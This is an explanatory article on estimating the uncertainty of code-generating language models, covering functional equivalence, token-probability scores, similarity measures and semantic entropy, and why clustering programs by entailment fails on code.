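# Estimating a code model's uncertainty when different programs do the same thing

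## What does it mean for a code model to be unsure, and when are two programs the same?

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs from instructions in ordinary language. Code editors use such models to finish the function a person is typing, and software agents use them to write and run code over many steps with little supervision. Wrong code often runs without an error and returns a bad result. Uncertainty estimation is the attempt to score how far a user can rely on each answer. Many methods for code sample several programs for the same task and measure how much they agree. But two programs can differ in every line and still do the same job, so comparing their text may measure only differences in style.

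### Drawing programs from a model

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the instruction and the text so far. The software around the model picks one token and repeats the step. The probability of the whole program is the product of the chosen tokens' probabilities, so for any task the model defines a probability distribution over programs. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) treats a code model as such a distribution, a black box that returns a random program each time someone queries it. Each returned program is called a sample.

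A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favor the most probable tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add to 1. Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1 have about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The best temperature depends on the purpose. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that a small version of Codex, OpenAI's early code model, did best at 0.2 when it had one attempt per task, and at 0.8 when it had a hundred attempts and needed only one success.

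The usual measure of success is pass@1, the probability that a single sampled program is correct, which in practice means that it passes a benchmark's hidden tests. Chen and colleagues built one such benchmark, HumanEval, from 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. If *c* of *n* samples pass, the estimate of pass@1 for that problem is *c/n*. The estimated probability that at least one of *k* samples passes is 1 − C(*n−c, k*)/C(*n, k*), where C(*n, k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples out of *n*, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no passing program. Benchmarks report the average over problems, which hides differences between them. The largest Codex model had a pass@1 of 28.8 per cent on HumanEval, but on three example problems in Chen and colleagues' paper, its probabilities of passing were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A good uncertainty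 score would distinguish these problems without using the tests.

A program can pass a benchmark's tests and still be wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) used a larger set of tests for the same HumanEval problems and found errors in some programs that had counted as correct. Almost every model's results fell, by up to 19.3 per cent in pass@1. Uncertainty scores that researchers have checked against benchmark results may therefore have been judged partly on programs wrongly marked as correct.

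Someone who has good tests needs an uncertainty score much less. Trusted tests are an oracle, meaning any way of checking whether an output is right, and a reference solution is another. In the Codex results, a version of the model with further training solved 37.7 per cent of HumanEval with one sample per problem, and 77.5 per cent when the hidden tests were used to choose among a hundred samples. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, which requires no tests, the model solved 44.5 per cent, so most of the gain from extra samples was lost.

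In ordinary use, there is rarely an oracle to check whether a program does what the user meant. A compiler catches code that does not parse, but not valid code that does the wrong thing, and users seldom write thorough tests before asking for a new function. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) lists the decisions that an uncertainty score could then inform: whether to show a completion, which programs a human should review first, and when an agent should retry or hand the task on. Returning no program when the score is too high is called abstention.

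### When two programs are the same

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same result on every valid input. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, write this as *f(i) = g(i)* for all *i* in the input set *I*, where *f* and *g* are the functions that the two programs compute. Equivalent programs can differ in variable names, layout, algorithm and speed. Equivalence also depends on which inputs the task allows. For example, two functions that take a year and differ only on the input "hello" are equivalent if the task allows only whole numbers, but not if it also allows text.

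How similar two programs look is a poor guide to whether they do the same thing. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that finds the largest number in a list and one that finds the smallest. The two can be identical except that one has ">" where the other has "<".

No algorithm can decide functional equivalence for every pair of programs. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, which says that no algorithm can decide a property of what programs do unless all programs have that property or none do. If an algorithm could decide equivalence, it could also be used to decide whether any program A finishes on a given input. We would write a new function that runs A on that input, discards the result, and then correctly says whether a given year is a leap year. This function is equivalent to a correct leap-year program only if A finishes,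 because otherwise it never answers. Checking that equivalence would therefore tell us whether A finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do for every program and input.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. People and tools can still prove particular pairs equivalent, and if the valid inputs are few and both programs finish on all of them, running both on every input shows whether they are equivalent. When only some inputs are tested, one disagreement proves that the programs are not equivalent, but agreement on all the tested inputs does not prove that they are, because they may differ on an untested one.

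Every practical method therefore uses a stand-in for equivalence. The most common approach is to run each program on the same fixed list of test inputs and record the results in order as the program's output vector. Wei and colleagues put two programs in the same group if and only if their output vectors are identical. Such a group is a behaviour cluster, and its cluster mass is the share of samples that falls in it.

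A small invented example will serve from here on. The task is to write a function that says whether a year is a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar a year is a leap year if 4 divides it, except that a year ending in 00 must also be divisible by 400. Someone draws ten samples from a model, and no two have the same text. One packs the whole rule into a single line, one spreads it over nested conditions, one calls Python's built-in `calendar.isleap`, one asks whether February has 29 days, and so on. Six are correct, three forget the 400-year rule, and one checks only divisibility by 4. On four test years (T for "leap year", F for "not") they give these results:

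| Samples | What the program checks | 2023 | 2024 | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | The full rule | F | T | F | T |
| 7 to 9 | Divisible by 4, and not by 100 | F | T | F | F |
| 10 | Divisible by 4 | F | T | T | T |

The ten programs all differ as text, but their output vectors show three behaviours. The years 2023 and 2024 don't help distinguish these behaviours, because all ten programs give the same output for each of those years. The task has a single right behaviour, and Wei and colleagues make the same assumption. Requests that allow several right behaviours need separate treatment.

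### Entropy, AUROC and calibration

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all outcomes, where *p* is the probability of each outcome. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and another base only changes the scale. If all sampled programs behave alike, the entropy over behaviours is 0. Two equally common behaviours give 1 bit, and a nine-to-one split gives 0.47 bits. For the same samples, entropy over program texts can differ greatly from entropy over behaviours, which is a form of semantic entropy.

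AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct program has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two correct programs have uncertainty scores of 0.1 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.9. The score orders three of the four possible pairs correctly, all but 0.4 against 0.3, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC needs a reasonable number of both correct and wrong programs. *Code Is More Than Text* describes HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, as close to saturated for strong models, so those models produce few wrong programs to compare.

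AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. If a score is calibrated, 80 per cent of the programs it gives a confidence of 0.8 are correct. If ten programs each get 0.9 and six of them pass, the score is too confident by 0.3. Expected calibration error is the average of such gaps over bands of confidence.

A score can be passable at ranking programs and still be very badly calibrated. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested a score that compares numerical summaries of program texts, using database queries written by GPT-4o-mini. Its AUROC was 0.705, so it had some value for ranking the queries, but its expected calibration error was 0.756. Only 21 per cent of the queries were right, so an error that large implies an average confidence of about 0.97. Anyone who read the score as a probability would have trusted nearly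 every query.

Fitting a curve from raw scores to observed success rates can repair calibration afterwards. Ren and colleagues treat this as separate from measuring uncertainty because, they argue, the quality of the raw signal limits what calibration can achieve. They are right about the limit, because a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores corrects no misordered pairs and so leaves the AUROC unchanged.

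### Spread, ignorance and error

People who call a model "unsure" may mean that its samples vary, that it lacks the knowledge the task requires, or that its answer is likely to be wrong. Only the variation in samples can be observed directly without an oracle. Most methods are built on the hope that this variation tracks the other two.

Variation among samples depends partly on settings such as temperature, which don't change what the model knows. Valentin and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten programs for each MBPP task. Among the tasks where at least some of the outputs were wrong, the programs disagreed with one another on 54 per cent at temperature 0.2 and 81 per cent at temperature 1.0. Uncertainty scores from different temperatures are therefore not comparable.

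A model that varies its wording does not necessarily lack knowledge. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes a model that knows the answer and still produces several equally correct phrasings. Uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge is usually called *epistemic*, and uncertainty that comes from variability in the task or the language itself is called *aleatoric*, but papers define the two differently. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* treats uncertainty as epistemic when a model spreads its probability over many answers because it does not know the right one. Wei and colleagues split the total entropy into the average spread within each model, which they call aleatoric, and the disagreement between models, which they call epistemic. Under their definition, ten samples from one model give no information about the epistemic part, however little the model knows.

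The reverse case, a wrong answer with little variation, matters more for safety. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes errors that change with the random seed from errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because it learned a common misconception in training. Repeated sampling can expose only the first kind.

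Consistent errors are not rare in code. For Claude 4 Opus on HumanEval, Valentin and colleagues report that a sampled program gave the wrong output on a random input 6.3 per cent of the time, while two sampled programs gave different outputs only 0.7 per cent of the time. This gap is possible only if most of the wrong outputs came from cases where nearly all samples made the same mistake. Some of these cases may reflect faults in the benchmark, since a vague task description or a bad reference solution would produce the same pattern.

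A model can be confident in a wrong answer even when it knows the right one. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *HACK*, using factual questions rather than code. They selected questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then changed the prompt until it answered some of them wrongly. Between 9 and 43 per cent of those errors were made with high certainty. At least in that setting, knowledge and certainty vary separately, and a score computed from samples measures only certainty.

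### False merges and false splits

Any proxy for equivalence can group programs wrongly in two ways. A false merge puts programs that behave differently in the same cluster. If the leap-year tests leave out the year 2000, samples 1 to 9 all give F T F, so the three programs without the 400-year rule join the six correct ones. A false split puts equivalent programs in different clusters, for example if a method failed to recognise that the nested conditions and the call to `calendar.isleap` do the same thing.

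False merges always lower the entropy estimate and so understate uncertainty, while false splits raise it and overstate uncertainty. If two of four samples behave one way and two behave another, the true entropy is 1 bit, but a false merge reduces the estimate to 0. If all four are equivalent, a false split into two pairs raises the estimate from 0 to 1 bit.

Bouchard and colleagues measured false merges and false splits for a method in which a language model reads pairs of programs and judges whether they are equivalent, checking the results by running the programs. In Python, about 4 per cent of the clusters with more than one member contained programs whose outputs differed. Among programs with identical outputs, between 10.3 and 17.9 per cent were outside the main cluster for their behaviour. For database queries, that share was 42.4 to 45.1 per cent. Because the check used a finite set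 of tests, it probably missed some false merges and counted some programs that really do differ as false splits.

Bouchard and colleagues consider the false merge the more serious error because it raises confidence in wrong code, and they call the false split conservative. That ranking is reasonable when a wrong program does far more damage than a missing one. But false splits also do harm, because a system that abstains when uncertain will withhold correct programs. They can also be more common on some tasks than others. A task with many natural solutions gives a method more chances to split them, so it may look more uncertain than a task on which the model repeats one mistake.

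## Why do token probabilities and text comparisons mislead on code?

A score that counts each distinct text as a separate answer makes a false split whenever a model writes one solution in two ways. Measuring how similar the texts are reduces this error but introduces false merges, where programs that look alike but behave differently count as the same answer. Token probabilities and text comparisons still predict correctness to some extent. Developers have good reasons to want them to work, because they need no test inputs and no safe environment for running the code.

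### Scores computed from one output

The scores that take the least compute use only the probabilities of the tokens in a single program. Sequence probability is their product, *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_L for a program of *L* tokens, and it shrinks quickly with length. At 0.95 per token, it is 0.36 for a program of 20 tokens and 0.000035 for one of 200 tokens. At 0.9 per token, it is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the longer program, below the smallest positive number that the common 16-bit format float16 can hold. Adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities avoids this problem, which is called underflow.

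Using logarithms keeps a program's probability from becoming too small to compute with, but the score still depends on the program's length, and small differences in token probability still compound. If two 200-token programs have typical token probabilities of 0.95 and 0.94, the first is about eight times as probable as the second, although the model was almost equally sure at each step.

Length-normalised sequence probability corrects for length by taking the *L*-th root of the product, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Minimum token probability ignores everything except the least probable token. The scores react very differently to one doubtful token. Suppose a model gives all 200 tokens of a program a probability of 0.99, and then suppose that one of them had only 0.1:

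| Score | All tokens at 0.99 | One token at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.13 | 0.014 |
| Length-normalised sequence probability | 0.990 | 0.979 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The normalised score barely moves, because 199 confident tokens outweigh the doubtful one.

Token entropy also accounts for the tokens the model could have written instead. Bouchard and colleagues take the *K* most probable candidates at a position, rescale their probabilities to add to 1, and compute the entropy. They then divide by log *K* and subtract the result from 1. This gives the token negentropy, which is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if all *K* are equally likely. A program's score is the average or minimum token negentropy over its positions. *Code Is More Than Text* uses "top-K" to mean the *K* most uncertain positions in the program, and its score is the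 average entropy of those positions, with *K* set to 5.

### How much of the spread is only wording

Each of these scores describes a single text, but a model may divide its confidence in one behaviour among many texts. Suppose it gives two equivalent, correct programs a probability of 0.3 each and a wrong program 0.4. The most probable text is wrong, although the model gives the correct behaviour a total probability of 0.6. Treating 0.3 as the model's confidence in that behaviour understates it by half. Real code divides the probability among many more texts, because variable names and layout can vary without changing what a program does.

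Predictive entropy, the entropy over whole texts, takes every possible text into account, but it has the same problem. Each text has exactly one behaviour, so the probability of a text is the probability of its behaviour times the probability of that wording given the behaviour. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over all texts gives the chain rule for entropy:

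H(text) = H(behaviour) + H(wording given behaviour)

In the leap-year samples, wording accounts for about 61 per cent of the apparent uncertainty. The ten texts are all different, so each has a share of one tenth and their entropy is ln 10 = 2.30 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The three behaviours have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.90 nats. They have six, three and one wordings respectively, so the wording term is 0.6 ln 6 + 0.3 ln 3 + 0.1 ln 1 = 1.40 nats.

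The text entropy would still have been 2.30 nats if all ten programs had been correct, or if each had behaved differently. Whenever no two samples share a text, counting texts gives the same entropy for every task. An estimate based on the model's probabilities can vary from task to task, but it still includes the wording term, which depends largely on how many ways there are to write a solution.

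Wei and colleagues measured the effect on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. They drew twelve programs per problem from each of seven models and correlated the predictive entropy with the average share of hidden tests that the programs passed. A useful score would have a correlation close to −1, since programs should pass fewer tests when uncertainty is higher. The correlations were −0.43 and −0.42 for the two largest models, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-Coder-485B, and ranged from −0.11 to +0.27 for the other five. For three models the correlation was positive, so higher entropy went with slightly better programs. Entropy over behaviours had correlations between −0.60 and −0.74 for all seven models.

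Under the chain rule, predictive entropy can correlate positively or negatively with correctness, because the wording term need not be related to correctness. A developer who adopts predictive entropy for a new model therefore cannot even assume that higher values mean the code is more likely to be wrong.

### What token scores still predict

Scores from a single output do better than that result might suggest, at least on some models. Bouchard and colleagues compared uncertainty methods on 1,711 problems (1,055 in Python from LiveCodeBench, 386 in Java and 270 in SQL) using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three versions of Gemini 2.5. Each model wrote one answer per problem by greedy decoding, plus ten samples at temperature 1 for the methods that compare programs. A Python or Java answer counted as correct if it passed all the unit tests, and an SQL query if it returned the same result as a reference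 query. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five models.

| Score from one output | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised sequence probability | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.71–0.78 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Minimum token negentropy | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |

The 0.58 in Python is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, which solved 91 per cent of the problems. Its minimum token negentropy reached 0.77 on the same answers, so the token probabilities did hold information about its errors, and averaging had removed most of it. For one model on Java, minimum token probability matched the best method in the comparison, which needed ten extra samples and a language model to judge whether programs were equivalent. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that token scores work less well on SQL because its narrow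 syntax makes most tokens predictable whether or not the query is right.

The newest evidence is less favourable. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested 17 scores on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The problems came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add stronger tests to HumanEval and MBPP. Most of the scores used token probabilities, and the rest used text similarity or a language model's judgement. The best score for each pairing of model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, and the best score varied across pairings.

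Rathnasuriya and Yang also computed six scores from the prompt alone, before the model had written any code. For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, one of these reached 0.70, while the best of the 17 scores computed afterwards reached 0.67. A score computed before the program exists cannot detect a mistake in it, so at least for that model, much of the success of token scores may come from their correlation with task difficulty.

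In the same experiments, average token probabilities barely differed between correct and wrong programs. In one example, a correct program that compares every pair of elements in a list and a wrong one that compares only neighbours have similar averages. Across HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the average was at most 0.02 higher for correct programs than for wrong ones. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that call library functions, two models gave wrong programs the higher average. One of them, CodeLlama, averaged 0.956 on wrong programs and 0.943 on correct ones. None of the tenth of its programs with the highest averages passed, whereas a random tenth would have contained about seven that did.

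Training can raise a model's confidence without making that confidence more informative. When Rathnasuriya and Yang compared a base version of OpenCoder with the version trained to follow instructions, the average token probability of failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92. The AUROC of that average stayed close to chance, at 0.52 before the training and 0.51 after.

The two papers used different models, benchmarks and scores, so any of these may explain the gap between 0.70 and 0.80. *Look Before You Leap* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2023), a study later extended to newer models, had already found large variation between models. A score based on the least probable token had an AUROC of 0.91 for GPT-4o mini on HumanEval and 0.36 for CodeQwen1.5 on MBPP. Obvious errors were also easier to detect. The best AUROC for each open model was 0.095 higher on average when the wrong programs did not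 parse than when all the programs parsed. Early scores therefore succeeded partly by detecting errors that a compiler would have caught.

### Why one uncertain token can matter

Minimum scores tend to beat averages because one wrong operator or index can make a whole program fail, while a reader can usually recover the meaning of a sentence with one wrong word. *Code Is More Than Text* calls this token fragility. If a model gives similar probabilities to "<" and "<=" in a loop, that position may hold nearly all the evidence of a possible error, because the brackets, keywords and repeated names around it are easy to predict whether or not the program is correct.

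The paper's experiments fit this account. They cover five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, on HumanEval, MBPP and two sets of contest problems from the APPS benchmark. For every model, averaging the five highest token entropies gave an AUROC 0.065 to 0.126 higher than averaging all of them. The result improved as the number of token positions averaged rose from one to five, then levelled off.

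How well the top-5 score can replace repeated sampling depends on the model. For Qwen3-14B, it reached an average AUROC of 0.728, the same as the best baseline that compared ten samples, and took 2.3 seconds per HumanEval problem instead of 7.1. It was also close to that baseline for two other models. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Qwen3-32B, it scored 0.59 and 0.60, about 0.10 below the baseline.

A high-entropy token may also be harmless. A model may be unsure whether to name a variable `y` or `year`, but either name works. Entropy can also mislead in comments. For Qwen3-14B, the top-5 entropy of code tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.375 for comment tokens alone. The comment figure is below 0.5, which means that wrong programs tended to have more predictable comments. Removing the comments still did not help, since using all tokens gave 0.728, and the paper explains this only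 tentatively.

Conversely, a wrong program can contain no especially improbable token, in which case checking its least probable tokens won't reveal the mistake. Rathnasuriya and Yang averaged the probabilities of the least probable tenth of the tokens in each program. On BigCodeBench, that average was 0.73 for CodeLlama's wrong programs and 0.60 for its correct ones.

The model's internal activations may hold information that its output probabilities do not show. In a master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained small classifiers to predict correctness from these activations. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench in the best setting. Elaborate ways of choosing which tokens to examine did not consistently improve on a single fixed position. Such classifiers need access to the model's activations and to programs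 already marked right or wrong, and they lost accuracy in some settings that differed from their training data.

### Comparing texts and structures

With several samples, a method can ignore token probabilities and measure how similar the programs are. The simplest comparison counts shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. CodeBLEU, a standard measure of code similarity, combines this count with a weighted version of it. It also compares the programs' syntax trees, which show how expressions and statements nest, and their data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others. An embedding model instead turns each program into a vector, and the similarity of two programs is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

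None of these comparisons measures behaviour. If a function counts the marks in a list that are below 50, changing its test from `mark < 50` to `mark <= 50` changes its result for every list that contains a mark of exactly 50. Yet the data flow is identical, and the syntax trees differ only at the operator. If the program has 40 tokens and the changed n-grams occur nowhere else in it, a typical n-gram score for the two versions is about 0.93 out of 1. In the leap-year example, the call to `calendar.isleap` and the nested conditions are equivalent, but they share few n-grams and little structure. Similarity scores would therefore put the marks functions close together and the leap-year functions far apart, even though only the leap-year functions behave the same.

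Huang and colleagues ran into both errors. Renaming variables alone produced a large CodeBLEU distance between otherwise identical programs. Embeddings had the reverse problem. The average cosine distance between programs sampled from commercial models was 0.009, while the average CodeBLEU distance was 0.374. The narrow range of embedding distances helps explain why the embedding score for SQL queries, mentioned earlier, was so overconfident.

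The most developed method of this kind is HonestCoder, from *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). It samples 20 programs from the model at temperature 1 and computes four similarities for each pair: shared n-grams, shared subtrees of the syntax tree, shared data-flow links and the cosine between embeddings. It combines the four in a weighted sum, with weights tuned on separate training tasks, and takes the average over all pairs as the model's confidence in the task. If the confidence is below a threshold, HonestCoder tells the user that it cannot solve the task.

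Li and colleagues tested the combined similarity measure on Python and Java tasks with four models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.64 to 0.74, compared with 0.52 to 0.59 for average token probability. Most of the improvement came from comparing samples at all, since plain n-gram similarity scored only 0.01 to 0.025 below the full combination on the Python tasks. Embeddings alone scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on Java.

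Li and colleagues marked a task as passed if any of five programs passed its tests, so these figures show how well the score predicts whether the model can solve a task within five attempts. That is easier than predicting whether a given program is right. A task counts as passed even when four of the five programs are wrong.

Similarity also predicted fairly well whether a particular answer was correct. In the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, the average CodeBLEU similarity between the main answer and the ten samples had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81 on Python and 0.66 to 0.69 on Java. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on Java, it was the best of all the scores compared. This is probably because models often repeat much the same program when a task is easy, so similar text tends to accompany agreement in behaviour, though it doesn't measure it. On Python, where correct solutions vary more, asking a language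 model whether the programs were equivalent raised the AUROC to between 0.83 and 0.87.

Wei and colleagues compared the approaches more directly by keeping the entropy calculation fixed and changing only how they grouped the programs. Grouping programs by their outputs gave the strongest correlation with correctness on all four models they show. CodeBLEU came closer than embeddings, but it missed changes that alter the result but leave the control flow intact.

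### Combining text with plans and behaviour

*Code Is More Than Text* proposes measuring uncertainty at three levels. The lexical signal is the top-5 token entropy. For the algorithmic signal, the model is told to write ten step-by-step plans in ordinary language, without programming constructs, and the score measures how much the wording of their steps overlaps. For the functional signal, the model writes its own tests, and the score is the share that its program fails.

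Plans remove differences in variable names and loop style, and they can keep what matters for correctness. Qwen3-14B solved 98 per cent of 100 MBPP problems when given plans made from the reference solutions, compared with 54 per cent on MBPP without such plans. But two plans can still describe the same algorithm in different words, so comparing their wording can again falsely split them into different groups. On its own, the algorithmic signal had an average AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72, depending on the model.

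A weighted sum of the three signals averaged 0.776 across the five models, compared with 0.696 for the strongest method borrowed from natural language. The paper attributes this gain to the signals complementing one another, and their correlations were low, at 0.10 to 0.22. However, its results with one signal removed suggest that the three contribute unequally. On MBPP with Qwen3-Coder-30B, the full combination had an AUROC of 0.748, which fell to 0.746 without the token entropy, 0.739 without the plans, and 0.617 without the tests. Running the tests alone gave 0.731, so token entropy and plans together added only 0.017.

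## What is semantic entropy, and why does its usual way of grouping answers fail on code?

Scores based on tokens or text depend on a program's wording as well as its behaviour. Researchers had already met this problem in question answering. A language model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital is Paris", and an entropy over texts counts these as three different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed measuring the entropy over meanings instead, and called it semantic entropy. Several methods for code keep the paper's formula, but its way of grouping answers does not work for programs.

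### From texts to meanings

The probability of a meaning is the total probability of all the texts that express it. Write *x* for the prompt, *s* for a text and *c* for a meaning, treated as the set of texts that share it. Then:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over all texts s in c

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), summed over all meanings c

Suppose a model answers the question about France with "Paris", "Rome" and "London", at probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Each answer has a different meaning, so the entropy over texts and the semantic entropy are both 0.94 nats. If the second answer were "It's Paris" instead, the entropy over texts would still be 0.94 nats, but the first two answers would share one meaning with a combined probability of 0.9, and the semantic entropy would fall to 0.33 nats.

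Applying the formula requires deciding which answers share a meaning. Kuhn and colleagues treat two sentences as having the same meaning if each entails the other. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The service launched on 1 October 1998" entails "The service launched in 1998", but the reverse does not hold, so the two sentences go into different clusters.

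A natural language inference (NLI) model makes the decision. It takes two texts and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for this task on MNLI, a collection of labelled sentence pairs. They put the question before each answer because "Paris" on its own is not a claim and so entails nothing.

Grouping starts by putting the first sampled answer in its own cluster. The NLI model then compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster, in both directions. If both labels are "entailment", the answer joins that cluster, and if it matches none, it starts a new one. Ten answers need at most 45 of these two-way comparisons, and far fewer when most of them agree.

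Comparing an answer with only one member of a cluster is safe if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Sameness of meaning is transitive, but the labels from a classifier that makes mistakes may not be, so the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this and report that it caused no noticeable problem on their questions.

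### How well it worked on questions

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and CoQA, whose questions come with a passage that contains the answer. They drew ten answers per question from OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Semantic entropy predicted whether the model's main answer was right with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. This was a small gain over length-normalised entropy over texts, which reached 0.80 and 0.75. Counting the clusters gave 0.79 and 0.66.

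The gain was larger when the answers were whole sentences, which can be reworded in more ways than answers of a word or two. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over texts. They prompted GPT-3.5 to judge entailment instead of using DeBERTa, after checking that its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

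These results depend on the grouping being right most of the time. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 examples by hand for each question set, and DeBERTa matched their labels on about 93 per cent for TriviaQA and 95 per cent for CoQA. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers to CoQA questions were senseless strings of words from the passage, only 61 per cent of 100 hand-checked judgements were right. The formula was unchanged, but the poorer clusters made semantic entropy do worse than length-normalised entropy over texts.

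Long answers are hard to group for a different reason. Two paragraphs about the same person may agree on some facts, but each may include facts the other omits, so neither entails the other. For short biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into single factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and computed semantic entropy over new answers to those questions. This seems hard to do with a program, because whether a line is right depends on the rest of the code.

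### Several formulas under one name

It is impossible to list every meaning a model might express, so practical methods estimate semantic entropy from a few samples. Published methods weight the clusters differently, and on code the choice of weighting can reverse the conclusion.

The main version in Farquhar and colleagues adds up the length-normalised probabilities of the sampled texts in each cluster, then divides by the total so that the shares add to 1. Their second version, discrete semantic entropy, ignores token probabilities and uses each cluster's share of the samples. They needed it for GPT-4, which did not expose its token probabilities at the time, and it did about as well as the first version on questions. The 2023 paper gives a third formula, the unweighted average of −log p(c | x) over the clusters found.

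For example, a model might generate three wrong programs of 200 tokens each that all behave differently, so each forms its own cluster. If the geometric means of their token probabilities are 0.950, 0.914 and 0.907, their shares of the summed sequence probability are about 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001, because the small per-token differences compound over 200 tokens.

| How the clusters are weighted | Result in nats |
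|---|---|
| By sequence probability | 0.005 |
| By length-normalised probability | 1.10 |
| By share of samples | 1.10 |
| Unweighted average of −log p | 5.68 |

With the first weighting, the model looks almost certain of its wrong answer. With the second and third, it looks as uncertain as possible with three samples, since the highest possible entropy for three outcomes is ln 3 = 1.10.

The near-certain reading is hard to believe. If the three behaviours really had cluster masses of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001, three random samples would fall into three different clusters about once in four million attempts. The reading comes from mistakenly treating the three sampled texts as the whole distribution. Any single program of this length has a tiny probability, so almost all of the model's probability lies on unsampled programs. Weighting by probability is much safer for answers as short as "Paris",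 because a few texts can hold most of the probability.

The unweighted average has a different fault, which is that it counts each cluster once and so lets rare clusters dominate. Its value of 5.68 is far above ln 3, the maximum entropy for three clusters, so it cannot be their entropy. Kuhn and colleagues call the formula an unbiased estimator of semantic entropy. That would be true of an average over samples, given the right cluster probabilities, because common clusters would then count more often. In the example about France, the unweighted average falls only from 1.30 to 1.20 when "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" among the answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London", even though the method is meant to detect when answers share a meaning. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) argues more broadly that the 2023 paper gave semantic entropy no proper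 theoretical grounding, and derives its estimators afresh.

Implementation details also change the scale. Summing the negative logarithms instead of averaging them, and using base 10, gives 7.4 for the same three programs. An abstention threshold that works with one version is therefore meaningless for another, even though both are called "semantic entropy".

Evidence from code favours counting samples. Bouchard and colleagues computed the entropy on the same kind of clusters in two ways, from sample shares and by weighting each program by its length-normalised probability. Sample shares had the higher AUROC in 12 of their 15 pairings of a model and a programming language, tied in one and were slightly behind in two. The largest gap was for GPT-4o on SQL, at 0.775 against 0.624. A language model judged which programs were equivalent when forming these clusters, because the NLI model had failed.

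### Why entailment models merge different programs

An entailment model compares statements that can be true or false. The line `return year % 4 == 0` is an instruction, which is neither, so it cannot entail anything in the ordinary sense. The model still outputs one of its three labels, but it was trained on pairs of English sentences, so there is little reason to expect the label to reflect what the code does.

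Programs written for the same task also tend to look alike. They usually share a function name, input names and many keywords, and may differ only in one operator or a missing condition. The original method makes them look even more alike by putting the prompt before both answers. A trivia question adds only one short sentence, but the description of a contest problem can be longer than the program, so most of the text in the two inputs being compared would be identical.

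Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, used a DeBERTa model to cluster programs that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for HumanEval, ten per problem. They found the clusters inconsistent, and suggest that DeBERTa may have grouped programs by shared variable names or similar syntax. The average semantic entropy was 0.55, so DeBERTa did not always put all ten programs in one cluster.

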